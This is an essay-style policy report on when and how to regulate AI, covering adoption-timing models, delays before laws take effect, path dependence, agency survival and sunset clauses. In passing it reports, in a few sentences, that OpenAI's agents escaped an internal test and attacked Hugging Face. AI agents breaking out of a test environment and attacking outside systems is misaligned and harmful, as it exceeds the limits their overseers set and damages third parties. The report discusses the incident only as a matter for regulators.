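*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many industries, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will turn out to have very harmful uses, a "disaster". If it does, some industries that have switched cannot switch back and suffer the damage permanently. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

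Every year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. An industry should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster occurs if the technology is harmful, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and L is the total future loss of an industry that gets stuck.

In the numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear (λ = 0.05), and half the industries that have switched would get stuck (η = 0.5). An industry therefore starts with a yearly risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, of getting stuck with a harmful technology. If the damage is three times what the industry produces, the loss L is about 193 years of output, so the expected loss each year is almost a full year's output. After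 40 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 3 percent. The industry should then switch, because the expected loss is about 19 percent of what the old technology would produce, while the gain is about 27 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman found that the last industries should switch to a new technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The last industries should wait longer when growth is faster because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a few years' delay loses only a small part of the benefits if most of them lie far in the future. The first industries should still switch sooner with the faster-growing technology, after about nine years by Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, compared with 18 for the slower one.

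Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with the most harmful uses if those are also the most profitable. A separate tax for each industry could correct both problems, but officials would need to know a great deal about each industry. A simpler rule would let low-risk industries use the technology and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date.

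The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If a disaster took two years on average to appear instead of 20, the last industries would switch after about 12 years instead of 40 under the same formula. If the damage is smaller than the industry's output, the result about growth reverses, and a faster-growing technology should spread faster. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions and note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

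The model's assumption of a single unknown also fits AI imperfectly. A decade of safe use is reassuring if a technology stays much the same, but several safe years with weak chatbots are little evidence about the safety of an AI that can break into computer systems by itself. In this respect, the model may understate how hard it is to learn about AI's risks from experience.

### Harms that only show up in use

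In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and asks what happens if people learn only by using AI. His model has two periods, and the chance of noticing a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted AI. If half of them have, a real harm has a 50 percent chance of being noticed.

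With the figures from the earlier example, a benefit of 10 and possible damage of 50, a government that could learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 20 percent. Suppose instead that it can learn by allowing full use for one period and then withdraw AI if it turns out to be harmful. If p is the chance of harm, allowing AI is worth

(10 − 50p) + 10(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is below a third. At 25 percent, the government expects to lose 2.5 in the first period but gain 7.5 in the second. It's worth taking the early loss to find out.

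When nobody can reverse the adoption, learning makes the government more cautious if it is optimistic and sometimes bolder if it is pessimistic. At a 15 percent chance of harm, the best start in this example is about 70 percent of full use, whereas without learning it would be 100 percent. At 22 percent, the best start is about 44 percent, whereas without learning it would be zero. Gans's general results, compared with a world where nobody learns anything, are:

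| How people discover harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More early use | Less early use for optimists, sometimes more for pessimists |
| By testing it in a lab | No change | Less early use for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Regulators can learn about some harms by testing a model before release, but about others only once people use it. A test before release can show whether a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent. It can't show how chatbots will affect schools, because students and teachers change their behaviour in response. Gans gives a similar example, and adds that drugs and building materials suit advance testing because they behave much the same outside the lab as in it.

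The argument for learning through use is much weaker when the first clear sign of harm could be a mass killing. Gans was mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, not extinction or new weapons. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended more small-scale experiments, to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. But an experiment can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face.

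Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage scheme. The regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that a tax on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see their beliefs. The scheme depends on a trial large enough to reveal the harm and small enough to contain it. Such a trial may not exist for a model that can copy itself or attack outside systems.

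### Three clocks

In these models, the government can act as soon as it decides to. In practice, the public's exposure depends on when a law passes, when the regulator can use its new powers, and when an AI model first has the dangerous ability. The law protects nobody until the regulator can use those powers, but a long wait after it passes does no harm if the regulator is ready before the dangerous ability arrives.

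In an invented example, a dangerous ability already exists and brings a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year. If the regulator needs 18 months to start work, the chance of an incident before then is

1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 15 percent.

Suppose the chance of an incident is 10 percent a year without a working regulator. If a new regulator needs 18 months to start working, the chance of an incident before then is about 15 percent. If it needs only six months, the chance is about 5 percent. This ten-point difference exaggerates the benefit of starting sooner, because no regulator prevents every incident. If a working regulator halves the yearly chance to 5 percent, starting a year earlier lowers the chance of an incident over the whole 18 months from 15 percent to 10 percent.

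Nobody can predict exactly when a dangerous ability will arrive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. Its attitude then changed remarkably. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the executive order on frontier models, OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and the draft Great American AI Act all appeared in early June.

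The administration therefore issued an order within about two months of the announcement and finished a framework within about four. But governments that respond this quickly tend to prepare for the danger they have just seen, and this framework tests only for hacking, the ability that had just alarmed officials.

### How long the laws have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. According to CSIS, the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to amend the draft to cover generative models. The Act passed in May 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

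Because a bill was already moving through the European Parliament, lawmakers could add rules for general-purpose models much faster than if they had started from nothing. But the bill's list of high-risk uses came from a design that predated these models, which is partly why AI agents fit the list so badly.

The delay before enforcement mattered. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the AI Office could not yet demand documents or impose fines. It gained those powers a few weeks later, on 2 August.

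The rules for high-risk systems have taken even longer. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Technical standards were late, and many countries had not fully set up their authorities. Enforcing the rules on time would have meant judging companies against standards that did not exist. According to Uuk, the Commission is still taking comments, until January 2027, on a template for the rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027.

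California moved faster with SB 53, its second attempt. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had objected to that bill's new liability for AI harms, its requirement for shutdown capabilities and its rules on cloud customers. SB 53, which passed a year later, was less demanding and took effect three months after Newsom signed it. It requires publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, which takes much less preparation than running an approval system.

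The SAFE AI bill is at a much earlier stage. Its sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, for example, most of its rules would take effect after an 18-month delay, in January 2029, just before the next president took office. A new administration could then decide how strictly to apply them.

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so each of these delays covers several models:

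| Measure | Approved | Main duties or powers start | Delay | New models per developer during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | May 2024 | August 2026 (enforcement) | 26 months | 13 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | May 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 42 or 50 months | 21 or 25 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1 or 2 |
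| US voluntary framework | June 2026 | August 2026 (no binding powers) | 2 months | 1 |
| SAFE AI bill | Not passed | 18 months after passage | 18 months | 9 |

The last column uses the present pace of releases throughout, so it is only a rough guide. Also, many new models are small improvements that bring no new danger.

A regulator can use a delay to hire staff and try out its tests, and companies can use it to prepare. But a delay does not by itself make a regulator capable. The AI Office had more than two years between the passage of the law and the start of its enforcement powers, yet its evaluation unit had only 36 people at the end of that period.

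A short deadline can also be unrealistic. The 2025 Senate bill on advanced AI would have given the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to launch standardised tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department might have started in time because it already runs laboratories with classified facilities and weapons experts, but a new agency would probably still have been recruiting its first staff.

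### Laws that followed disasters

Many safety laws have passed only after people died. Starting in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the American drug industry, mainly about its high prices. By the summer of 1962, opponents had greatly weakened his bill. Then the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for more evidence. The sedative had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

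The new law only partly matched the disaster. Its best-known rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. The problem was its safety, and Kelsey had blocked it under a 1938 safety law. That law had also followed a disaster. Congress had left a drug bill unfinished for years until 1937, when a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people. The 1962 law did tighten control of drug trials, which mattered because the company had given thalidomide to thousands of Americans through doctors.

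In both cases, lawmakers already had a bill, as they did for oil spills. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, but it passed a law within 17 months of the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American policy after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster was more likely to change policy when organised groups already had proposals. So drafting a law can be useful even when it has no immediate chance of passing.

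Disasters don't always lead to strong laws. In 2017 criminals stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau. Congress gave people the right to freeze their credit files for free but passed no general law on data security. People are also more likely to remember disasters that changed the law, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how reliably governments respond.

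Laws written in a hurry can also go wrong. After a series of lead-paint toy recalls in 2007, Congress required outside testing of children's products. The rules were so broad that they threatened small toymakers and sellers of second-hand children's books. The safety agency suspended some of the testing, and in 2011 Congress loosened the law.

The AI incidents of 2026 have led to many proposals but so far no federal statute. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill to let the government shut down risky models. In September, ARI and other groups urged Senate leaders to respond strongly to the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. But the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall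 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs was still citing the break-ins when her office announced the SAFE AI outline in November.

These incidents warned lawmakers without killing anyone, which makes them a much better occasion for a law than a catastrophe would be, but they are also easier to ignore. A government that waits for a disaster to create political support accepts the harm from that disaster, and a first AI disaster might be far worse than a chemical spill.

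### Staged designs and the case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that early rules may rely on poor tests. In 1975 California began requiring the foam in furniture to resist a small flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers passed the test by adding flame retardants, and many sold the same furniture nationwide. Researchers later found that the chemicals built up in people's bodies and did little in real fires, where the fabric usually burns before the foam. California did not replace the test until 2013.

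An AI law could make the same mistake by requiring a particular score on a particular test. Developers would train their models to pass, so the score would soon mean less. If officials still had to approve any model that passed, a bad test could be worse than none. The NRC's critics would add that an early rule can hold back a useful technology for decades.

This is a good reason to delay detailed tests, but a weaker reason to delay creating the regulator. Officials learn to oversee companies partly by doing it, so a government that waits for expertise before creating a regulator may wait a long time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the open questions about AI testing "are not reasons to delay". They would start now, state plainly that early results deserve only provisional confidence, and require the regulator to revise its methods regularly.

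A staged law would begin with measures that do not depend on good tests. Several proposals already contain suitable parts:

- **Staff.** The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the usual civil service scale and would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets.
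- **Emergency powers.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the government renewed it, as Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent.
- **Checks by government before private auditors.** ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government verify developers' safety work at first, because there is no private market for this yet. Approved private bodies could gradually take over, but the government would keep its authority to act.
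- **Principles before detailed rules.** The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues favour could apply while the government urgently builds up its expertise. More detailed rules would follow as safety practices mature.

Each part has a weakness. A regulator with an emergency power but no experts is more likely to act on poor evidence, as may have happened with the June order against Anthropic's models. The expiry dates limit the damage from a false alarm, but 45 days is most of the time between one model and the next. The regulator should therefore have expert staff before it gets the power, or at least at the same time. Broad principles are also harder to enforce than precise rules, because an official has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which takes expertise that a new regulator lacks. Schuett and colleagues assume that officials will find this easier than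 writing detailed rules, and they accept that more rules might be better if that is wrong.

The choice between speed and quality also depends on what happens to a bad rule. Suppose, in another invented example, that the yearly chance of a serious incident is 10 percent with no regulation, 8 percent with either weak rules or early powers alone, and 5 percent with good rules. Over three years:

| Plan | Chance of an incident |
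|---|---|
| Good rules after 6 months | 17% |
| Early powers after 3 months, good rules after 18 | 19% |
| Nothing until good rules after 18 months | 21% |
| Weak rules after 6 months, never improved | 23% |

Good rules after six months would be best, but they may be impossible while the tests are so poor. The staged plan beats waiting by only two percentage points because early powers achieve little in this example. Rushing in weak rules is the worst option if they stay in force. If Congress replaced them with good ones after 18 months, the chance would be about 19 percent, as low as under the staged plan.

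## How early choices persist

Whether Congress would replace weak AI rules with good ones after 18 months depends on how easily it can change a decision that people have already adapted to. Political scientists call it path dependence when an early step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. Because of path dependence, one small early difference can leave two otherwise similar countries with very different laws. Lock-in is the extreme case, where turning back has become very costly or politically difficult.

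In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) described path dependence as a process of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it more rewarding to stay on it. The standard illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Early draws are as random as later ones, but they affect the long-run mix of colours far more. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected long-run share of red rises from one-half to two-thirds. If red is drawn when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, the expected share rises only to 51/101, or 50.5 percent.

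Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists four reasons Pierson gave for why early choices are especially likely to persist in politics. People have to act together to change anything, binding institutions govern much of political life, and those who hold power can use it to gain more. Politics is also so complex and opaque that voters often cannot tell which policy caused which result. While a company with a bad product loses customers, a bad law may last for decades because nobody can prove that it is bad.

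Unlike the urn, a law has opponents, who may push back harder as its costs become clear. How long an AI law would last depends on how strong that opposition is relative to the forces keeping the law in place.

### Why a rule tends to stay

A law stays in force unless someone repeals it. Repealing an American statute takes majorities in both houses of Congress, usually 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and the president's signature. So 41 senators can keep a rule that most of Congress would no longer pass. They can also block a new rule that most of Congress wants, so the absence of a law persists in the same way.

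People who gain from a rule will also defend it. In 2002 the US Internal Revenue Service promised not to build its own free online system for filing tax returns, and in exchange tax software companies offered free versions to people on lower incomes. The companies then lobbied for years against a government system. The agency dropped its promise in 2019 and launched its own service in 2024, but the government closed it after two filing seasons. A law that required private verifiers to test AI models could create a similar group. If CAISI later became able to run better tests itself, the verifiers would have a financial reason to oppose the change.

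Companies sometimes come to prefer a rule they once fought. In 2018 American power companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its limits on mercury pollution, because they had already spent about $18 billion complying. Suppose an AI safety rule costs a developer $50 million at first and $5 million a year afterwards. Once the developer has paid the initial cost, repeal would save it only $5 million a year but would spare a new competitor the full $50 million. Wallsten worries about this effect when a premature rule is bad, because money and skilled people then go to the wrong kind of work.

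An agency's first employees shape it long after they leave, since they write its manuals and choose their successors. Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, notes that legislators can decide at the start whether lawyers, economists or people with technical training will staff an AI regulator. Lawyers would probably build it around documents and cases, and engineers around tests. Secrecy can also become a habit. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security classifications expand when nobody has defined their limits, so they favor deciding what the regulator may publish before it makes its first classified finding.

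When other governments copy a rule, the government that wrote it cannot correct the copies. Brazil modelled its 2018 privacy law on the EU's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the EU law, but that would not change Brazil's. American states have already copied one another's definition of a critical safety incident, so three legislatures would have to act to close the gap in that definition that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

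### The growing power of companies left alone

Waiting can also limit a government's later choices. Callander describes AI regulation as a race in which a government learns what rules it needs by watching companies use the technology. Meanwhile, the companies grow and use some of that growth to gain political power. Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible from the start, whereas in Callander's account it is reversible at first and gradually becomes irreversible.

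An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a government chooses in advance when to legislate. Each year it has a 30 percent chance of working out the right rule, if it has not already done so, but its chance of being able to pass that rule falls by a fifth. After t years, the chance that it can pass the right rule is

(1 − 0.7^t) × 0.8^t,

which is 24 percent after one year, 34 percent after three and 27 percent after five. If the industry gained power so quickly that the chance of passing the rule halved every year, the government would do best to legislate after one year, with only a 15 percent chance of success.

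Callander thinks an industry's political power depends on money, but also on how many voters work in the industry or supply it, where they live, and whether the public likes its companies. One proposed remedy is to keep the richest parts of the AI industry separate from the parts with many jobs and popular products. That would be a drastic step for a government that wants AI to develop quickly. A milder remedy is to put one agency in charge of AI early, before companies can seek out the friendliest of several.

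Established companies can also use political power against new ones by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. Callander expects later entrants to copy that approach to avoid trouble. A safety standard written around today's models could therefore keep a safer kind of model off the market.

Callander bases this account on reasoning and does not measure how quickly the window closes. The history of American tobacco suggests that the window can reopen after a long time. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes until 2009.

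### Procedures that bind later officials

Lawmakers sometimes design a choice to last. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that members of Congress use administrative procedures to keep an agency close to their wishes after they have stopped watching it. A law can settle whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs and who may sue it. These procedures can lead later officials to mostly the results that the original lawmakers favoured.

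One example is the burden of proof, which fell on companies for new medicines and on the government for industrial chemicals. Few new medicines reached the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency restricted hardly any chemicals, without any official having to be especially strict or lenient.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs how American federal agencies make rules, may be another case. It gave companies and citizens more say when agencies make rules and stronger rights when agencies enforce them, which made existing policies harder to change. A Democratic Congress passed it in June, and the Democrats lost both houses that November. One theory is that they expected to lose power and wanted to protect the programmes of the previous decade. Both parties voted for the act, however, so the motive is uncertain.

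A procedure can also preserve a choice that nobody meant to keep. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing industry standards without the usual hearings. The agency used this shortcut to set limits on workers' exposure to hundreds of chemicals, and many of those limits were based on research from the 1960s. In 1989 it tried to tighten or add 376 limits in a single rule. An appeals court threw out the rule in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately, and most of the original limits still apply.

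Dickinson calls this problem ossification. Changing a rule becomes so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and turn to guidance and informal pressure, which are harder for the public to check. An AI law would risk the same problem if it let a regulator adopt the tests of 2027 in a few months but required years of hearings to replace them. The FRONTIER bill would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so if later officials found that smaller models had become dangerous, they would need a new act of Congress to lower it.

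### What happened after close referendums

Persistence is hard to measure because popular policies last longer than unpopular ones for reasons unrelated to path dependence. To address this, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to a vote since 1900 and that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share they needed to pass. A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote was about as popular as one that won 49.5 percent, and the weather could have decided which one passed. If many more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force decades later, the result of the vote must have caused the difference.

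Policies that barely pass a vote are much more likely to be in force decades later than policies that barely fail. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a profile from Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, puts the gap at 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Many of the policies that barely failed passed within a few years or decades, but few did after that, so narrow failures also tend to last.

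Freitas-Groff looked for the cause and found little sign that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies created their own supporters. The explanation that fit best was that people stopped paying attention. This is evidence that defaults are powerful, and it counts somewhat against the idea that policies last mainly because their beneficiaries defend them. The pattern was similar across topics and for both left-wing and right-wing policies, but weaker for policies that affected more people directly or had received more news coverage.

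AI gets heavy news coverage, so the main features of an AI law may not last as long as an ordinary state measure. The obscure parts, such as the definition of an incident or the method for counting computing power, will probably last longer because few people outside the industry will look at them again. These details therefore deserve particular care when they are first written, even if they seem too dull to debate.

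The results may also overstate the effect in Congress, where failed bills often passed later in a weaker form. Taxes showed a similar pattern. Likewise, California Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger frontier AI bill and signed a milder one a year later. In cases like these, the first vote affects how strong the law is more than whether one passes.

### How often governments abolish agencies

Government agencies close more often than many political scientists used to think. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 American agencies had disappeared over half a century, but his count missed any agency that opened and closed during that period.

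Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted every sizeable US agency created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutions. Of 426 agencies, the government had abolished 251 by the end of the period, or 59 percent. (The article gives 62 percent, which does not match its own figures.) Lewis then estimated how various conditions changed an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it would end in a given year if it had survived until then:

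| Condition | Effect on the yearly chance of abolition |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute, instead of the executive branch acting alone | About half |
| The president belongs to a different party from the one in office at the agency's creation | Up by about 67 percent |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About double |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times |

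The risk of abolition was greatest, more than tripling, when one party had created an agency while controlling the whole government and the other party then took full control. Lewis concluded that founders who try to protect an agency through its structure may be wasting their effort. He suggested that precise statutes, procedures and budget rules might protect their policies better.

The two studies seem to conflict because Freitas-Groff asked whether a policy was still in force, while Lewis asked whether an organisation still existed. For example, Lewis counts the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 as the end of an agency, even though Congress created a new board to carry on the commission's remaining regulatory work.

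The duties in an AI law may well outlast the body that enforces them. Developers then don't have to learn new rules after every election, but the public benefits much less if the agency that takes over has no staff or no interest in enforcement. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still had all its legal powers in February 2025, when its acting head told employees to stop nearly all of their work.

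### The US AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Act

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In June, 19 months after the institute was announced, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to concentrate on helping American industry and on demonstrable national security risks.

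The institute had most of the risk factors that Lewis identified. The executive branch had created it, the new president came from the other party, and that party also controlled Congress. Multiplying Lewis's estimates gives a yearly risk of abolition about seven times that of an agency created by statute, under a friendly president and a divided government. But Lewis would probably not have counted the change as an abolition, because the body stayed inside NIST and kept testing models. Lewis acknowledges that counting agencies whose mission changed beyond recognition would raise the total.

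The US centre has been unstable since its relaunch too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre also stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

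Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre about six months earlier, and neither the invitation nor the move required a vote.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Lewis's average applies, a statute would roughly halve the centre's risk of abolition. It would not stop a president from moving senior staff, and it would restart the reports only if it required their publication.

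European law has been harder to undo. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026, but they remain law, with new dates. By contrast, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to sue over AI, before it became law. Opponents can defeat a proposal if it stalls, but to change an existing law they need the Parliament and the member states to agree. Still, a second or third postponement would start to look much like repeal.

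Company promises are easier to change than either. Wallsten recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic cited competitive pressure when it dropped a commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. The company didn't need a legislature's consent, though it did have to explain the change to the public.

### Sunset clauses and duties to review

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas most laws stay in force until they are repealed. If a hypothetical rule without a sunset clause has a 5 percent chance of being repealed by Congress each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If a second hypothetical rule needs renewal every three years, with even odds each time, its chance of surviving three renewals, over nine years, is 0.5^3, or 12.5 percent. To match the first rule over those nine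 years, it would need an 86 percent chance at each renewal.

The odds of renewal depend on who loses if the law lapses. Congress has renewed the FDA's drug review fees six times in a row since 1992, because companies want quick reviews and the agency needs the money. But a law can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, had support in both parties but expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute. Congress took six weeks to revive it temporarily. The draft Great American AI Act would extend it through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

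The strongest objection to sunset clauses is that a protection may expire when people need it most. If a safety rule works, legislators see several years without a serious incident and may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Meanwhile, the models have become more capable and, if Callander is right, the companies have become better at lobbying. An expiry date also lets opponents prepare in advance, and they only have to prevent a renewal vote for the rule to lapse.

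The effect of a sunset clause depends on what rules apply once the provision ends. When a safety duty expires, developers no longer have to meet it, but when a bar on state laws expires, states can regulate again, which protects the public if the federal rule is weak. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a sunset clause of the second kind. But temporary bars can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and removed its end date in 2016. Companies had come to depend on the ban, and few legislators wanted to let it expire because that would have looked like a tax increase.

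Lawmakers could make a safety duty more likely to be renewed by tying it to something developers want. If developers' protection from lawsuits expired on the same day as their duty to undergo audits, they would have a reason to ask Congress to renew both. But they might also use each renewal to bargain for weaker audits, much as drug companies negotiate over the FDA's deadlines.

A duty to review is gentler, because the law stays in force whatever the reviewers conclude. It also counters the inattention that Freitas-Groff found, by requiring someone to look again at a forgotten rule. But legislators can ignore such duties. Since 1976 a US statute has required each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end a national emergency that the president has declared, yet Congress let decades pass without holding a vote. Reviews probably work better when a named official has to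 publish findings by a set date and a court can order the official to complete a late review.

Letting a regulator set thresholds suits technical quantities that are expected to change, but it needs limits because the regulator could use this power to grant exemptions with little public notice. A law could let the regulator raise or lower a threshold if it publishes its reasons, and have the change lapse after a year unless the legislature approves it. If the change lapsed, the old threshold would return, so there would always be one in force.

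Of these tools, sunset clauses seem best suited to emergency powers, preemption and tests that will soon be out of date. The case for an expiry date is weaker for basic duties to report incidents and keep records, because they cost little and will be needed however the technology develops.

### Which choices are hardest to undo

Governments are now making several of these choices at once, and some are much easier to correct than others. The order below, from easiest to hardest to correct, is a judgement, and the drafting of a particular law could change it.

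| Choice | What reversing it takes | Who is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | An official's decision if the law delegates the threshold, otherwise a new law | Companies that a wider rule would bring in |
| Funding source | A budget vote for tax money, a new law for a fee or levy | Whoever would have to pay instead |
| Legal form | Usually a new law, then moving staff, contracts and secure systems | The body's employees, or the members of an industry-run regulator |
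| Preemption | A new law, then time for states to rebuild their expertise | Developers that have planned around one national rule |
| Published model weights | Nothing can reverse it | |

The range of AI systems a regulator covers is the easiest early choice to change, but only if officials can change it themselves. A threshold fixed in a statute is harder to change, and legislators would be less likely to revisit it because the subject is dull.

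A secure source of money protects a regulator from some opponents but not from others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut its funding through the annual budget. But in 2025 its acting head declined to ask for the next payment. A regulator funded by a levy on computing power could lose its money in the same way if the president chose the person who collected the levy.

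An arrangement that exists only by executive order is the easiest legal form to change, as the AI Safety Institute's case showed. An industry-run regulator would probably be the hardest, because its members would have paid for it, helped to choose its board and built their procedures around its rules. Nguyen and colleagues think that design choices made now could decide whether such a body earns trust for decades or needs rebuilding after its first crisis. A pilot with a fixed end date would make rebuilding easier if the government kept enough experts of its own to take over.

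Federal preemption of state AI laws is hard to undo fully. Congress could lift the bar in a single vote, but the states would have gone years without hiring testers or learning from incidents. The preemption law could reduce this damage by suspending existing state rules instead of cancelling them, so that they take effect again automatically when the bar ends, and by letting state officials keep collecting reports in the meantime.

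Publishing a model's weights is the only choice in the table that no later government can correct, whereas a decision to withhold them is easy to reverse. Some of the danger from publishing fades as defenders use the same model to find and fix flaws in their software. The danger that the model will help someone make a pathogen does not fade this way, because nobody can patch the human body as they would software.
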